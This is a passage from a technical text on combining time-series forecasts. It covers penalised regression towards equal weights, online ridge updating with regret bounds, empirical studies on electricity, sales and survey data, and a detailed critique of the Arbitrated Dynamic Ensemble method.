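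Diebold and Shin argue that the lasso is right to drop some forecasters but wrong to shrink the remaining weights towards zero. Their equal-weight lasso uses the penalty λ Σ |wᵢ − 1/M|, which sets many weights to exactly 1/M and so tends not to drop any forecasters. The equal-weight versions of lasso and ridge can be fitted with any ordinary lasso or ridge program. The user subtracts the plain average of the forecasts from each outcome, regresses the result on the forecasts with the ordinary penalty, and adds 1/M to each coefficient.

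| Method, with λ = 1 | Weight on A | Weight on B | Forecast if A predicts 5 and B predicts 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (no penalty) | 1.77 | −0.75 | 4.37 |
| Ridge | 0.54 | 0.46 | 5.46 |
| Ridge towards equal weights | 0.55 | 0.47 | 5.55 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0 | 5.02 |
| Lasso towards equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.51 |
| Plain average (no fitting) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.50 |

Diebold and Shin proposed the partially egalitarian lasso. The ordinary lasso first chooses which forecasters to keep, and a second regression then shrinks the weights of the k that remain towards 1/k.

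Diebold and Shin tested all of these methods on the European Central Bank's survey, using 23 forecasters of euro-area GDP growth a year ahead and at most 20 past quarters to fit the weights. The plain average had an RMSE of 1.50, compared with 1.51 for ridge and 1.52 for the lasso, even though they chose each penalty in hindsight to give the lowest error. For ridge towards equal weights, the best penalty was the largest they tried, which reproduced the plain average. The partially egalitarian lasso had an RMSE of 1.40. It kept about three forecasters and did best when it averaged them equally.

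The difference between 1.40 and 1.50 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known the best penalty. Diebold and Shin therefore designed simpler rules that needed no penalty. One rule, which chose a subset as Elliott and Liao do, with at most six forecasters and a window length also chosen from past data, had an RMSE of 1.38 (p = 0.11). This probably overstates the gain, because they designed the rules after seeing what worked on the same survey and measured past errors against revised GDP figures that nobody had at the time.

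Pooling many similar series gives the lasso far more data per weight. Godahewa and colleagues fitted a single lasso with non-negative weights to the logarithms of four forecasts, using all the series in a dataset. It had a lower average percentage error than the plain average on four of six datasets, for example 26.7% against 29.6% for visits to Wikipedia pages. It did worse on household electricity, with 24.5% against 22.7%.

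### Choosing the penalty

Ridge needs the procedure that Hasson and colleagues used, which fits the weights on one window and chooses the penalty on a later one. With five validation windows, you would fit the weights on windows 1 and 2 for each candidate penalty and measure the error on window 3. You would then fit on windows 1 to 3 and test on window 4, and fit on windows 1 to 4 and test on window 5. Finally, you would refit the weights on all five windows, using the penalty with the lowest total error.

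Leaving out single rows at random usually gives too small a penalty, because rows from the same day often have similar errors.

Candidate penalties should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Diebold and Shin tried 200 values from about 0.0000003 to 3.3 million. With the equal-weight target, the largest penalty should be big enough to reproduce the plain average, so that the procedure can choose that average.

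With few windows, the choice of penalty is noisy. A cautious rule is to take the largest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. This is safer when the method shrinks toward equal weights rather than zero, because too large a penalty then only leads back to the plain average. In Diebold and Shin's data, the errors of ridge and lasso with a zero target kept rising as the penalty grew, while those of the equal-weight versions levelled off at the error of the plain average.

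The error on the windows used to choose the penalty also understates the error on new data. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* avoids this by using three successive periods, one to fit the weights, one to choose the shrinkage and one to test the result. The elastic net, which mixes the ridge and lasso penalties, was the best penalised method in the second period. Its settings were chosen on that period, so only results from the third can show whether it really forecasts better.

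**Scaling.** The effect of a given penalty depends on the size of F′F. If the example's data were ten times larger, a penalty of 1 would have the effect that 0.01 has now, and getting weights of 0.54 and 0.46 would take a penalty of 100. Changing the units of electricity demand from GW to MW multiplies the penalty needed for the same weights by a million. When one regression covers several series, dividing each by its own scale, as described earlier, keeps the largest series from determining both the weights and the effect of the penalty.

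F′F also grows with the number of rows, so the same λ matters less as the record gets longer. That is reasonable, because more data should count for more against the prior. But some programs divide the squared errors by the number of rows, so a λ chosen in one program can be far too strong or too weak in another.

Many regression programs also standardise each input column, which makes sense when the inputs have different units. Base forecasts all have the same unit, and Diebold and Shin did not standardise them. Standardising would penalise forecasters with more variable forecasts more heavily, and an equal-weight target on the standardised columns would no longer mean equal weights on the forecasts.

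**Non-negative weights.** Requiring the weights to be non-negative also stabilises them. In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone found that fitting weights to a large panel of euro-area forecasters was workable if the weights had to be positive and sum to one. On the four dates, non-negative least squares gives A a weight of 1.02 and B a weight of zero, so it drops one of two almost equally good forecasters. Adding a ridge penalty of 1 brings B back, and the constraint then makes no difference. Using both helps with larger pools, because the constraint keeps the combination from moving opposite to any forecaster and the penalty spreads the weight among similar ones. If the weights must also sum to one, a lasso penalty has no effect, because the sum of their absolute values is always one.

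### Refitting at every date

A ridge combiner can update its weights after every outcome, and it doesn't need to reprocess the whole history. It stores the current weights w and the matrix P = (F′F + λI)⁻¹. When the next outcome y arrives, with f the column of base forecasts for that date, the update is

g = P f / (1 + f′P f)

w ← w + g × (y − f′w)

P ← P − g f′P

These weights are exactly the ones a full refit would give. The computation per date grows with the square of the number of forecasters and does not depend on the length of the history.

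The example starts from the weights given by ridge towards equal weights, 0.55 for A and 0.47 for B. A predicts 5 and B predicts 6, so the combination is 5.55. If the outcome is 5.2, the update raises A's weight to 0.61 and lowers B's to 0.39. The two forecasts differed by much more than before, so this one date gives a lot of information about how to divide the weight between them.

Online ridge has a regret guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. Exponential weighting in its basic form competes with the best single forecaster, but online ridge competes with the best fixed set of weights, including negative ones. Let G be the largest error the combiner makes and d₁ to d_M the eigenvalues of F′F after T dates. For any fixed weights u,

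total squared error of online ridge ≤ total squared error of u + λ Σ (uᵢ − 1/M)² + G² Σ ln(1 + dⱼ/λ)

The proof compares online ridge with the best penalised fit in hindsight. Their totals differ by the sum, over dates, of the squared error times f′Pf, using the updated P. Each f′Pf is at most that date's increase in log det(F′F + λI), and these increases add up to the last sum in the bound.

If no forecast is larger than B in absolute size, the last term is at most G² M ln(1 + TB²/λ). With ten forecasters, data between 0 and 1, λ = 1 and errors of at most 0.2, this bound is 2.8 after 1,000 dates, or 0.0028 per date. After 10,000 dates it is 3.7, or 0.0004 per date. The growth is logarithmic because the estimation penalty after n dates is roughly proportional to M/n, and the sum of 1/n up to T grows like ln T.

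Vovk and, separately, Azoury and Warmuth proved bounds of this kind in the early 2000s, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi present them in their 2006 book *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. A variant adds the current date's forecasts to F′F before predicting. Its bound depends on the largest outcome rather than the combiner's own largest error, which is hard to know in advance.

The guarantee is about fixed weights, and old dates count as much as recent ones. If the forecasters' relative skill changes, a common remedy is to multiply the stored sums F′F and F′y by a factor just below one at each date. A factor of 0.99 gives the combiner an effective memory of about 100 dates.

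### Online ridge on French electricity demand

Gaillard and Goude (2015), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating experts*, tested online ridge at EDF, the French electricity company. Every day at noon from September 2011 to mid-June 2012, they forecast demand in EDF's market for each of the next 48 half-hours, leaving out public holidays and the days next to them. Ridge started from equal weights and shrank the learned weights towards them. Gaillard and Goude tuned the penalty as the outcomes came in.

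They started with three base forecasters. One added up smooth effects of weather and calendar, another was a regression on whole daily demand curves, and the third looked for similar patterns in past demand. From these they built 130 more. Sixty were copies trained on random samples of days, 24 gave extra weight to days with particular temperatures, 45 were trained to offset another forecaster's errors, and one combined a medium-term model with a short-term correction.

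| RMSE in MW | 3 forecasters | 133 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 744 | 744 |
| Online ridge | 638 | 557 |
| Exponential weighting | 624 | 578 |
| Fixed share | 625 | 581 |
| ML-Poly | 626 | 565 |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight, non-negative and summing to one | 629 | 521 |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight, unrestricted | 629 | 479 |

ML-Poly, another online rule, gives each forecaster its own learning rate. Gaillard and Goude ran ML-Poly, exponential weighting and fixed share, using the version of each that competes with the best non-negative weights. They estimated the uncertainty in each RMSE at about 10 MW.

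With three forecasters, ridge did slightly worse than the other online rules. With 133 it did best, probably because negative weights are useful when many forecasters are nearly identical. But the gap in error between ridge and the best unrestricted weights in hindsight grew from 9 MW to 78 MW, which shows how much harder it is to learn so many weights. Using a subset of 15 to 90 forecasters could have brought ridge's error below 530 MW, but only if the subset had been chosen in hindsight. A plain average of the ridge and ML-Poly forecasts had an error of 541 MW, lower than either alone. The tables don't include the plain average of the base forecasters, so they don't show how much of the gain over the best single model came from learning the weights.

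Two of the top three teams in a contest to forecast a city's electricity demand during the COVID-19 lockdown used online combination, according to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021).

### Using current forecasts as well as past errors

Ridge learns from past forecasts and outcomes, but the current forecasts also contain information. One that is far from all the others may come from a data error. Su and colleagues' method uses both sources. It chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise, in its simplest form,

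Σ wᵢ² (fᵢ − f̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

where f̄ is the plain average of the current forecasts. The first part penalises weight on forecasts far from the average. The second is a ridge penalty whose target, s, is a set of weights estimated from past errors.

Suppose three forecasters predict 60, 61 and 65 GW, and their past errors suggest weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which give a combined forecast of 62.3 GW. With λ = 10, the weights become 0.31, 0.40 and 0.28, and the forecast falls to 61.8 GW. The third forecaster has the best record but loses weight because its prediction is far from the others. This is a mistake if it has information the others lack, and a larger λ reduces the weight it loses.

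Su and colleagues estimate s by assuming every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation, which avoids estimating a full covariance matrix. They also use an alternative penalty, Σ sᵢ ln(1/wᵢ), which responds more strongly to changes in s. Some versions take the logarithm of the first part of the formula, so a very distant forecast loses less weight. Their final forecast averages six versions, each with a λ chosen on rolling windows.

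They tested this on 154 series of Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition, combining the forecasts of the top teams. They used the first 21 days of forecasts to learn the weights and the next seven to test them. The benchmarks included scikit-learn's standard stacking method, which is a ridge regression. The table gives the root mean squared scaled error, which is the RMSE divided by the RMSE of a forecast that repeats the previous day's value.

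| Teams combined | Plain average | Ridge stacking | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.430 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.560 | 0.337 |
| 15 | 0.351 | 0.935 | 0.335 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 2.314 | 0.339 |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.788 | 0.345 |

Ridge stacking did very badly, which Su and colleagues blame on its unrestricted weights and the short history. The penalty was probably also far too small. By default, the scikit-learn method tries only penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10, which would have almost no effect on raw sales figures because a store sells thousands of items a day. The worst result, with 20 teams, fits this explanation, because 20 weights and an intercept can fit 21 days exactly. With 50 teams, many sets of weights fit exactly, and even a tiny penalty picks the set with the smallest weights. The failure is therefore weak evidence against ridge with a well-chosen penalty and target.

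Su and colleagues' method beat the plain average by 2% to 6%. The test covered only one week, and the pool of teams came from the competition's final ranking, which depended partly on that week. Every combiner used the same pool, though. The estimated target weights alone beat the plain average by 2.3% with 15 teams and 4.2% with 50, so part of the method's gain came from those weights.

The second test used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. The target weights alone did slightly worse than the plain average, perhaps because forecasters come and go and past accuracy is a less reliable guide. The full method still had lower errors than the plain average, by 4.1% for GDP growth, 5.7% for the change in unemployment and 2.5% for inflation, averaged over the current and next quarters. The GDP gain was not significant at the 5% level. Ridge stacking was much worse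 than the plain average in five of the six cases, but it had the lowest error of any method for next quarter's change in unemployment.

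## Arbitrated ensembles: predicting each forecaster's error

A ridge combiner gives a forecaster the same weight on calm and stormy days, unless someone fits separate weights for the two. An arbitrated ensemble changes the weights with the conditions, because each base forecaster has an arbiter that predicts the size of its next error.

Suppose forecaster A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 3 in volatile ones, and forecaster B's have the reverse. The two kinds of period are equally common, and the errors are unbiased and uncorrelated. A and B are equally accurate overall, so the best fixed weights are 0.5 each, which give a mean squared error of 2.5. A combiner that knew which kind of period was coming could put 0.9 on the better forecaster and 0.1 on the other, for a mean squared error of 0.9. More history wouldn't improve the fixed weights. Weights based on a recent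 window of errors would adapt when the period changed, but only after the new errors had come in.

In practice, an arbiter has to infer which kind of period is coming from the data available when the forecast is due. Arbitration therefore works only when the forecasters' relative accuracy varies with something measurable, such as volatility or the season. Cerqueira and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Aiolfi and Timmermann, who found that some models' relative accuracy varied over time while others were persistently good or bad. Arbitration adds nothing for the consistently good or bad models, because fixed weights already handle them.

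### From learned referees to ADE

The idea comes from classification, the task of assigning each example to a category. In *Integrating multiple classifiers by finding their areas of expertise* (1996), Koppel and Engelson used the training examples to learn where each classifier was reliable, then classified each new example with the classifier that was most reliable for it. This was significantly more accurate than the best single classifier or a learned rule for combining them.

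Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001) developed the method further in *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees*. They trained one referee per classifier to learn where that classifier is reliable, and again let the most reliable classifier decide each case. This was significantly more effective than several kinds of voting. If two of three classifiers are unreliable on some type of example, they can outvote the third, but the referees can identify the third as the most reliable. They also found that accuracy rose greatly when the referees' inputs included intermediate concepts from inside the classifiers as well as the features of the example.

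Cerqueira and others first applied the method to forecasting, with little change, in a 2017 case study of solar radiation, where it improved on stacking. *Arbitrated Ensemble for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, 2017) then reworked it as the Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble (ADE). A longer paper, *Arbitrage of forecasting experts*, added a step for correlated forecasters.

ADE differs from the referee method in three main ways. It predicts the size of an error, because a numerical forecast is rarely just right or wrong. It averages several forecasters, where Ortega and colleagues chose one. It also trains its arbiters before the first forecast is due, using out-of-sample errors from the training history. The original method started training referees only once the system was running, so they had few examples to learn from at first.

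### How arbitration differs from stacking and mixtures of experts

Arbitration also resembles the mixture of experts, a kind of neural network in which a "gate" sets how much each of several smaller networks contributes.

| | Stacking | Mixture of experts | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the extra model outputs | The combined forecast | A weight for every expert | The size of one forecaster's error |
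| Its usual inputs | The base forecasts | Features of the situation | Features of the situation |
| Number of extra models | One | One | One per forecaster |
| When the base models train | Beforehand | Together with the gate | Beforehand |

A stacking model works with all the base forecasts at once, so it can learn that two of them are nearly identical or that all of them are too low. An arbiter is trained on data about only one forecaster, so it can learn neither. ADE, like greedy ensemble selection, can't correct a bias that all the base forecasters share.

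In return, the number of inputs to each arbiter doesn't grow with the number of forecasters. In the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues, an arbiter had at most 37 inputs. Adding a forecaster means training one more arbiter and leaving the others unchanged, whereas least-squares stacking of 50 forecasters has to estimate 50 weights from one table.

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), introduced the mixture of experts and showed that it could split a vowel-recognition task into parts simple enough for very small networks. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, explain how the training produces this specialisation. The gate turns the features of a case into weights gᵢ with the softmax function, and the output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs yᵢ. After each training case, with actual value y, the algorithm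 calculates how much credit each expert deserves. If all the experts have the same error scale σ, this is

hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−(y − yᵢ)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−(y − yⱼ)²/2σ²)

The gate's weights then move towards the h values, and each expert corrects its own error in proportion to its h. If two experts have gate weights of 0.5, σ is 1, and their errors are 1 and 3, their h values are 0.98 and 0.02. The gate shifts towards the first expert for similar cases, and that expert also receives almost all of the correction. Over many cases, this makes each expert specialise. In a simulated robot-arm task, Jacobs and Jordan gave the gate the identity of the arm's payload but not its mass, and different experts came to control light, medium and heavy payloads. The mixture also learned faster than a single network.

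Joint training requires experts that can learn in small steps from weighted errors, which suits neural networks better than ARIMA or a seasonal repeat. Arbitration works with any forecaster that produces a record of past forecasts. However, its forecasters don't become specialists through training, because each one learns from the whole history. The arbiters can only use existing differences in skill. Cerqueira's doctoral thesis *Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), which restates ADE, therefore relies on a varied pool, since different kinds of model make different assumptions about the data.

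### ADE step by step

The full procedure is:

1. Train the base forecasters on the training history.
2. Produce out-of-sample forecasts for past dates with the growing blocks described earlier, and record each forecaster's absolute errors.
3. For each forecaster, fit a random forest that predicts its absolute error from the features known when the forecast was due. This is its arbiter.
4. When a new forecast is due, calculate each forecaster's mean absolute error over the last 50 observations. The better half form the committee, and the rest get zero weight for now.
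5. Run the committee members' arbiters and turn the predicted errors into weights.
6. Move some weight from each forecaster to higher-ranked ones whose recent forecasts correlate with its own.
7. Average the committee's forecasts with these weights.

If êⱼ is the predicted absolute error of forecaster j, step 5 first rescales the predicted errors so that the best committee member gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

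sⱼ = (largest ê − êⱼ) / (largest ê − smallest ê)

Dividing each sⱼ by the sum of all of them gives weights that sum to one.

Cerqueira and colleagues gave the arbiters the same inputs as the forecasters. These were the most recent 6 to 30 values of the series, depending on the series, and seven statistics calculated from those values: the mean, standard deviation, skewness, local trend, serial correlation, long-range dependence and degree of chaos. The inputs did not identify the hour or the day of the week. For half-hourly data, 30 values cover only 15 hours, so an arbiter could learn that a forecaster does badly at weekends only if those 15 hours look different at weekends. A user with calendar or weather data could add it to the inputs.

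**The arbiters.** A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows. In these tests, a series of 3,000 values had 1,500 for training. That made ten blocks of 150 and gave each arbiter about 1,350 errors to learn from.

Errors are a noisy target, because an accurate forecaster sometimes misses badly and a poor one is sometimes close. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the absolute error averages 0.80σ and has a standard deviation of 0.60σ. For forecaster A above, whose σ is 1 in calm periods and 3 in volatile ones, even a perfect arbiter would explain only about 26% of the variance in the absolute errors. If σ were 2 in calm periods and 3 in volatile ones, it would explain 6%. An arbiter can therefore be useful even when its predictions of individual errors look poor, but it needs many rows to find a pattern that weak.

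**The committee.** A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so an arbiter can't predict an error larger than any it was trained on. If a forecaster breaks down because a data feed fails, its arbiter may go on predicting ordinary errors. The committee step will remove the forecaster after 50 bad forecasts in a row. The forecaster can return when its recent errors get smaller.

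### A worked example

Suppose the arbiters predict absolute errors of 2, 3, 4 and 6 units for the four forecasters on a committee. The gap between the largest and smallest errors is 4, so the rescaled values are 4/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 0. They sum to 2.25, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights in the third row of the table.

| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 | Forecaster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
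| Predicted error | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Weight after step 6 | 0.603 | 0.204 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Forecast | 100 | 104 | 110 | 90 |

Step 6 takes the forecasters in order of weight. Each one passes weight to every forecaster ranked above it, and the amount is

correlation of their recent forecasts × weight of the higher-ranked one × weight of the lower-ranked one

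Suppose that over the last 50 observations, the forecasts of 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, those of 1 and 3 had 0.2, and those of 2 and 3 had 0.1. Forecaster 2 passes a weight of 0.9 × 0.444 × 0.333 = 0.133 to forecaster 1, which leaves forecaster 1 with 0.578 and forecaster 2 with 0.200. Forecaster 3 then passes 0.2 × 0.578 × 0.222 = 0.026 to forecaster 1 and 0.1 × 0.200 × 0.197 = 0.004 to forecaster 2. Forecaster 4 has no weight to pass.

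The combined forecast is 0.603 × 100 + 0.204 × 104 + 0.193 × 110 = 102.7. Without step 6 it would be 103.6, and the plain average of the four forecasts is 101.

To test these weights, suppose the predicted errors are exactly right and the forecasters' errors are unbiased, normal and correlated to the same degree as their forecasts. Then the weights from step 5 give a mean squared error 17% higher than that of forecaster 1 alone, and the weights from step 6 give one 5.5% higher. The best non-negative weights on the first three forecasters would be 0.86, 0 and 0.14, with a mean squared error 9% lower than forecaster 1's. So step 6 moves the weights in the right direction here, but the combination is still less accurate than forecaster 1 alone.

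### What the rescaling ignores

The worst committee member gets zero weight, however good it is, so in a committee of two the better forecaster gets all the weight. If all the predicted errors are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and a program needs a separate rule for that case.

The weights also depend only on the relative spacing of the predicted errors. Predicted errors of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.04 give the same weights as 2, 3, 4 and 6, even though the first four forecasters are practically equal and a plain average would be safer. Inverse-error weights would be about 0.25 each for the nearly equal errors, and 0.40, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.13 for errors of 2, 3, 4 and 6.

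One very poor forecaster has the opposite effect. If the fourth predicted error is 60 instead of 6, the other three get weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Forecaster 1 then loses most of its advantage over forecaster 3, even though the fourth forecaster contributes nothing. The committee step makes this less likely by removing forecasters that have done badly recently.

The 2017 version of ADE used the softmax function instead, with weights proportional to exp(−êⱼ). Softmax keeps every member and responds to the size of the gaps between predicted errors, but its weights depend on the units. Predicted errors of 2, 3, 4 and 6 GW give weights of 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01, while the same errors in MW put almost all the weight on the first forecaster. ADE's rescaling gives the same weights in any unit. Cerqueira and colleagues found that softmax did not improve on this rescaling in their later experiments.

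### What the correlation step does

Cerqueira and colleagues write that a forecaster fully correlated with higher-ranked ones loses all its weight to them, but their printed formula doesn't do this. If forecasters 1 and 2 in the example had a correlation of 1, forecaster 2 would lose 1 × 0.444 × 0.333 = 0.148 to forecaster 1 and keep 0.185. The share it loses equals the correlation times the higher-ranked forecaster's weight, which is below one as long as the lower-ranked forecaster has any weight left. To remove a perfect copy, the penalty would have to be the correlation times the lower-ranked forecaster's weight alone.

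Cerqueira's R package uses the same formula, multiplying the correlation by both weights in *R/sequential-reweight.R*. In a committee of 25 with evenly spaced predicted errors, the weights run from 0.08 down to 0, so a perfect copy of the top-ranked forecaster, ranked second, would lose only 8% of its weight.

A bigger problem is that the step measures the correlation between forecasts, while in theory the benefit of combining them depends on the correlation between their errors. Good forecasts of the same series correlate strongly because they follow the same series. If a series has a variance of 100 over the last 50 observations, and two forecasters track it with independent errors of variance 4, their forecasts have a correlation of 0.96. Their errors are uncorrelated, which makes them good candidates for averaging. If all the forecasters in the example had correlations of 0.96, step 6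 would change the weights from 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222 to 0.71, 0.21 and 0.08.

In a pool like that, the step mainly moves weight towards the top-ranked forecasters and doesn't separate real copies from useful alternatives. With the committee of 25 and correlations of 0.95 throughout, the top forecaster's weight rises from 0.08 to about 0.19. Cerqueira and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They give the example of two forecasters, one always too low and the other always too high, whose forecasts are highly correlated but whose errors cancel. They suggest a measure of redundancy that takes the actual values into account.

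### The test on 62 series

Cerqueira and colleagues tested ADE on 62 half-hourly, hourly and daily series, each with 949 to 3,000 values. The series included water consumption in Porto, solar radiation, river flows, hospital energy use and internet traffic. The pool had 50 forecasters from 13 families, such as Gaussian processes, neural networks, random forests, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Many differed only in their settings.

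For each series they picked 15 random cut-off points. At each one they trained everything on the preceding 50% of the series and forecast the next 25% one step at a time, learning each actual value before making the next forecast. They did not retrain anything during the test period, although the committee kept changing as errors came in. The table counts the series on which ADE had a lower or higher RMSE than each alternative, with differences within 1% counted as draws.

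| Alternative | ADE won | Draw | ADE lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the half with the best past performance | 13 | 45 | 4 |
| ML-Poly | 14 | 43 | 5 |
| Recent-window weights | 24 | 35 | 3 |
| Stacking with a random forest | 34 | 16 | 12 |
| Plain average of all 50 | 35 | 24 | 3 |
| ARIMA alone | 37 | 17 | 8 |
| Exponential weighting | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Best forecaster on the training data | 53 | 6 | 3 |
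| Fixed share | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| Original arbitration, choosing one forecaster | 59 | 2 | 1 |

ADE had the best average rank of all the methods and rarely lost. Unlike the trimmed mean described earlier, the trimmed average in the first row drops the forecasters with the worst records, so it resembles ADE's committee with equal weights. The difference in performance between the two methods therefore comes mostly from the arbiters and the correlation step. That difference was less than 1% on 45 of the 62 series.

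This result isn't surprising, because ADE weights its forecasters fairly evenly. With 25 committee members and evenly spaced predicted errors, step 5 spreads the weight about as widely as an equal-weight average of 18 forecasters. Going from 25 similar forecasters to 18 slightly better ones seldom changes the error much.

The plain average was a weak baseline. It included all 50 forecasters, and the neural networks rank last in Cerqueira and colleagues' chart of individual ranks. Averaging in several copies of a poor model raises the error, and any method that drops poor models avoids this. ADE's 35 wins over the plain average are therefore mostly evidence that choosing forecasters helps, and the trimmed average chose them nearly as well without arbiters.

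Stacking lost to ADE on 34 series and won on 12, the best result against ADE of any method in the table. Its level-1 model was a random forest that took the 50 base forecasts as inputs, so it has the weaknesses of the tree-based combiners described earlier, including that it can't forecast beyond the range of its training outcomes. Cerqueira and colleagues reduced that problem by differencing series with a trend, which means forecasting the changes instead of the levels.

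Ting and Witten's results with decision trees, and Bosch and colleagues' with nonlinear combiners, suggest that a linear model would have been a stronger baseline on tables this small. Cerqueira and colleagues mention Gaillard and Goude's ridge combiner in their review of related work, but they did not test it or any other penalised regression of the outcome on the forecasts, so their experiment doesn't show whether ADE would beat ridge. The closest method to ridge that they tested was online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each outcome in the direction that would have reduced the error. ADE won 38 times against it, drew 23 and lost once.

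The counts of wins and losses carry less information than 62 separate trials would, because ten of the series are share prices of aerospace companies over the same four years, 13 are air-quality readings from a single Italian city, and the 15 test periods within each series overlap. In the Bayesian test that Cerqueira and colleagues used, only 13 of the 34 wins over stacking and 3 of the 12 losses had a probability above 95%.

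### Which parts of ADE matter

Cerqueira and colleagues also compared ADE with versions of itself that lacked one part or did it differently.

| Variant | Full ADE won | Draw | Full ADE lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the forecaster with the lowest predicted error | 50 | 11 | 1 |
| No committee, weight all 50 forecasters | 25 | 34 | 3 |
| Softmax weights and no correlation step (the 2017 version) | 15 | 46 | 1 |
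| No correlation step | 8 | 53 | 1 |
| Add predicted errors to the forecasts, then average | 55 | 2 | 5 |

Averaging the forecasts matters most. Using only the forecaster with the lowest predicted error prevents errors from cancelling and relies heavily on the arbiters being right. In the example with forecasters A and B, this beats equal weights only if the arbiters identify the better forecaster at least 81% of the time, because a wrong choice gives a mean squared error of 9. Giving the chosen forecaster a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1 lowers the break-even point to 75%. The choice is harder in practice, with dozens of forecasters that differ much less than A and B do.

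The committee helped on 25 series. Without it, 49 of the 50 forecasters get some weight, and an arbiter trained on old data may predict a low error for a forecaster that has recently become inaccurate. Cerqueira and colleagues then tried 117 combinations of committee size and window length on the 33 series of 3,000 values. Committees of around half the pool did best. For a given committee size, the window length mattered little unless it was extremely short.

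The last variant in the table uses an arbiter that predicts the signed error, to correct each forecast before averaging. It lost badly, but the result is hard to interpret. Cerqueira and colleagues define the error as the forecast minus the actual value and say that they added the predicted error to the forecast, which would push a forecast that is already too high even higher. If only the description is wrong, the result suggests that signed errors are hard to predict. If the experiment made the same mistake, the result is no evidence against correcting the forecasts.

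Dropping the correlation step made less than 1% difference on 53 series. Cerqueira and colleagues also added the step to other rules that estimate weights, and its effect depended on the rule.

| Rule | Better without the step | Draw | Better with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent-window weights | 4 | 31 | 27 |
| Online gradient descent | 21 | 26 | 14 |
| ML-Poly | 27 | 27 | 8 |
| Exponential weighting | 33 | 25 | 4 |
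| Fixed share | 41 | 20 | 1 |

They leave the reason for future work. One explanation that fits is that the step mainly concentrates weight on the leading forecasters. Recent-window weights are usually close to equal, so some extra concentration helps when there are 50 forecasters of mixed quality. Exponential weighting and fixed share can already put most of the weight on a few forecasters, and the step makes the combination depend on even fewer. If this is right, the step's gains come from favouring better forecasters and have little to do with redundancy.

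The manual for the R package, *Dynamic Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, 2020), lists the correlation step as off by default, so a user who keeps the default settings gets the version that tied with full ADE on 53 of the 62 series. The other defaults match the paper: a committee of half the pool, chosen on the last 50 observations, with linear rescaling and random-forest arbiters.

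To see how many forecasters ADE needs, Cerqueira and colleagues drew random sets of 5 to 100 forecasters from a pool of 100 and compared each set with the full pool, repeating this 30 times. Larger sets did better on average and varied less, but the difference was negligible above 50 forecasters.

**Training the arbiters early.** On the same 33 long series, Cerqueira and colleagues compared several training schedules, fitting on the first 70% of each series and testing on the rest. The version whose arbiters learned only from errors made after the system started running, as in the original method, had the worst average rank. This supports using the training history. Retraining both the forecasters and the arbiters ranked best, and retraining only the forecasters was negligibly better than retraining only the arbiters.

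### Running cost and limits

With 50 forecasters and ten blocks, ADE needs 450 fits to collect the past errors, 50 to train the final forecasters and 50 to train the arbiters. The plain average needs only 50 fits. ADE took longer than every other method that Cerqueira and colleagues tested, and at least several times as long as the trimmed average. They call this running time its main limitation. A single arbiter that predicts all the errors together would need less computation, but they note that it becomes cumbersome with a large pool of forecasters.

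A joint arbiter might also learn more from the same data. On a day that is hard to forecast, all 50 errors tend to be large, and each arbiter has to learn this separately. The weights depend only on the differences between the forecasters' errors, so a model that predicted those differences directly could ignore the part of the error they share.

Cerqueira and colleagues also propose using the arbiters' uncertainty. When an arbiter's trees disagree strongly, the ensemble could make its weights more equal. This would address the weakness in the rescaling, which gives four nearly equal forecasters very different weights even when their predicted errors differ by less than the arbiters' own errors.

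Drift is harder to handle because arbiters learn how past conditions affected errors, so they help most when those conditions return. If a series enters new conditions, both the forecasters and the arbiters are out of date, and only the committee step still adapts. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest tracking the ensemble's loss and retraining or adding forecasters when it gets too high. Later researchers have developed variants for drifting series and data streams.

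The experiments covered only forecasts one step ahead, made from the series' own past, with immediate feedback. Forecasting every hour of the next day with 50 forecasters would require either 1,200 arbiters, one per forecaster and step, or a shared arbiter that takes the step as an input. The committee could use only errors from forecasts whose outcomes were already known, so its latest 24-hour-ahead error would come from a forecast made a day earlier. The features would also describe conditions a day before the hour in question, making it harder to predict which forecaster will do well. The experiments used frequently sampled series to have enough rows to train the models. A monthly series with ten years of history would leave each arbiter fewer than 120 errors, and even a perfect arbiter might explain only a few per cent of their variance.

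## Later ways of matching forecasters to the series at hand

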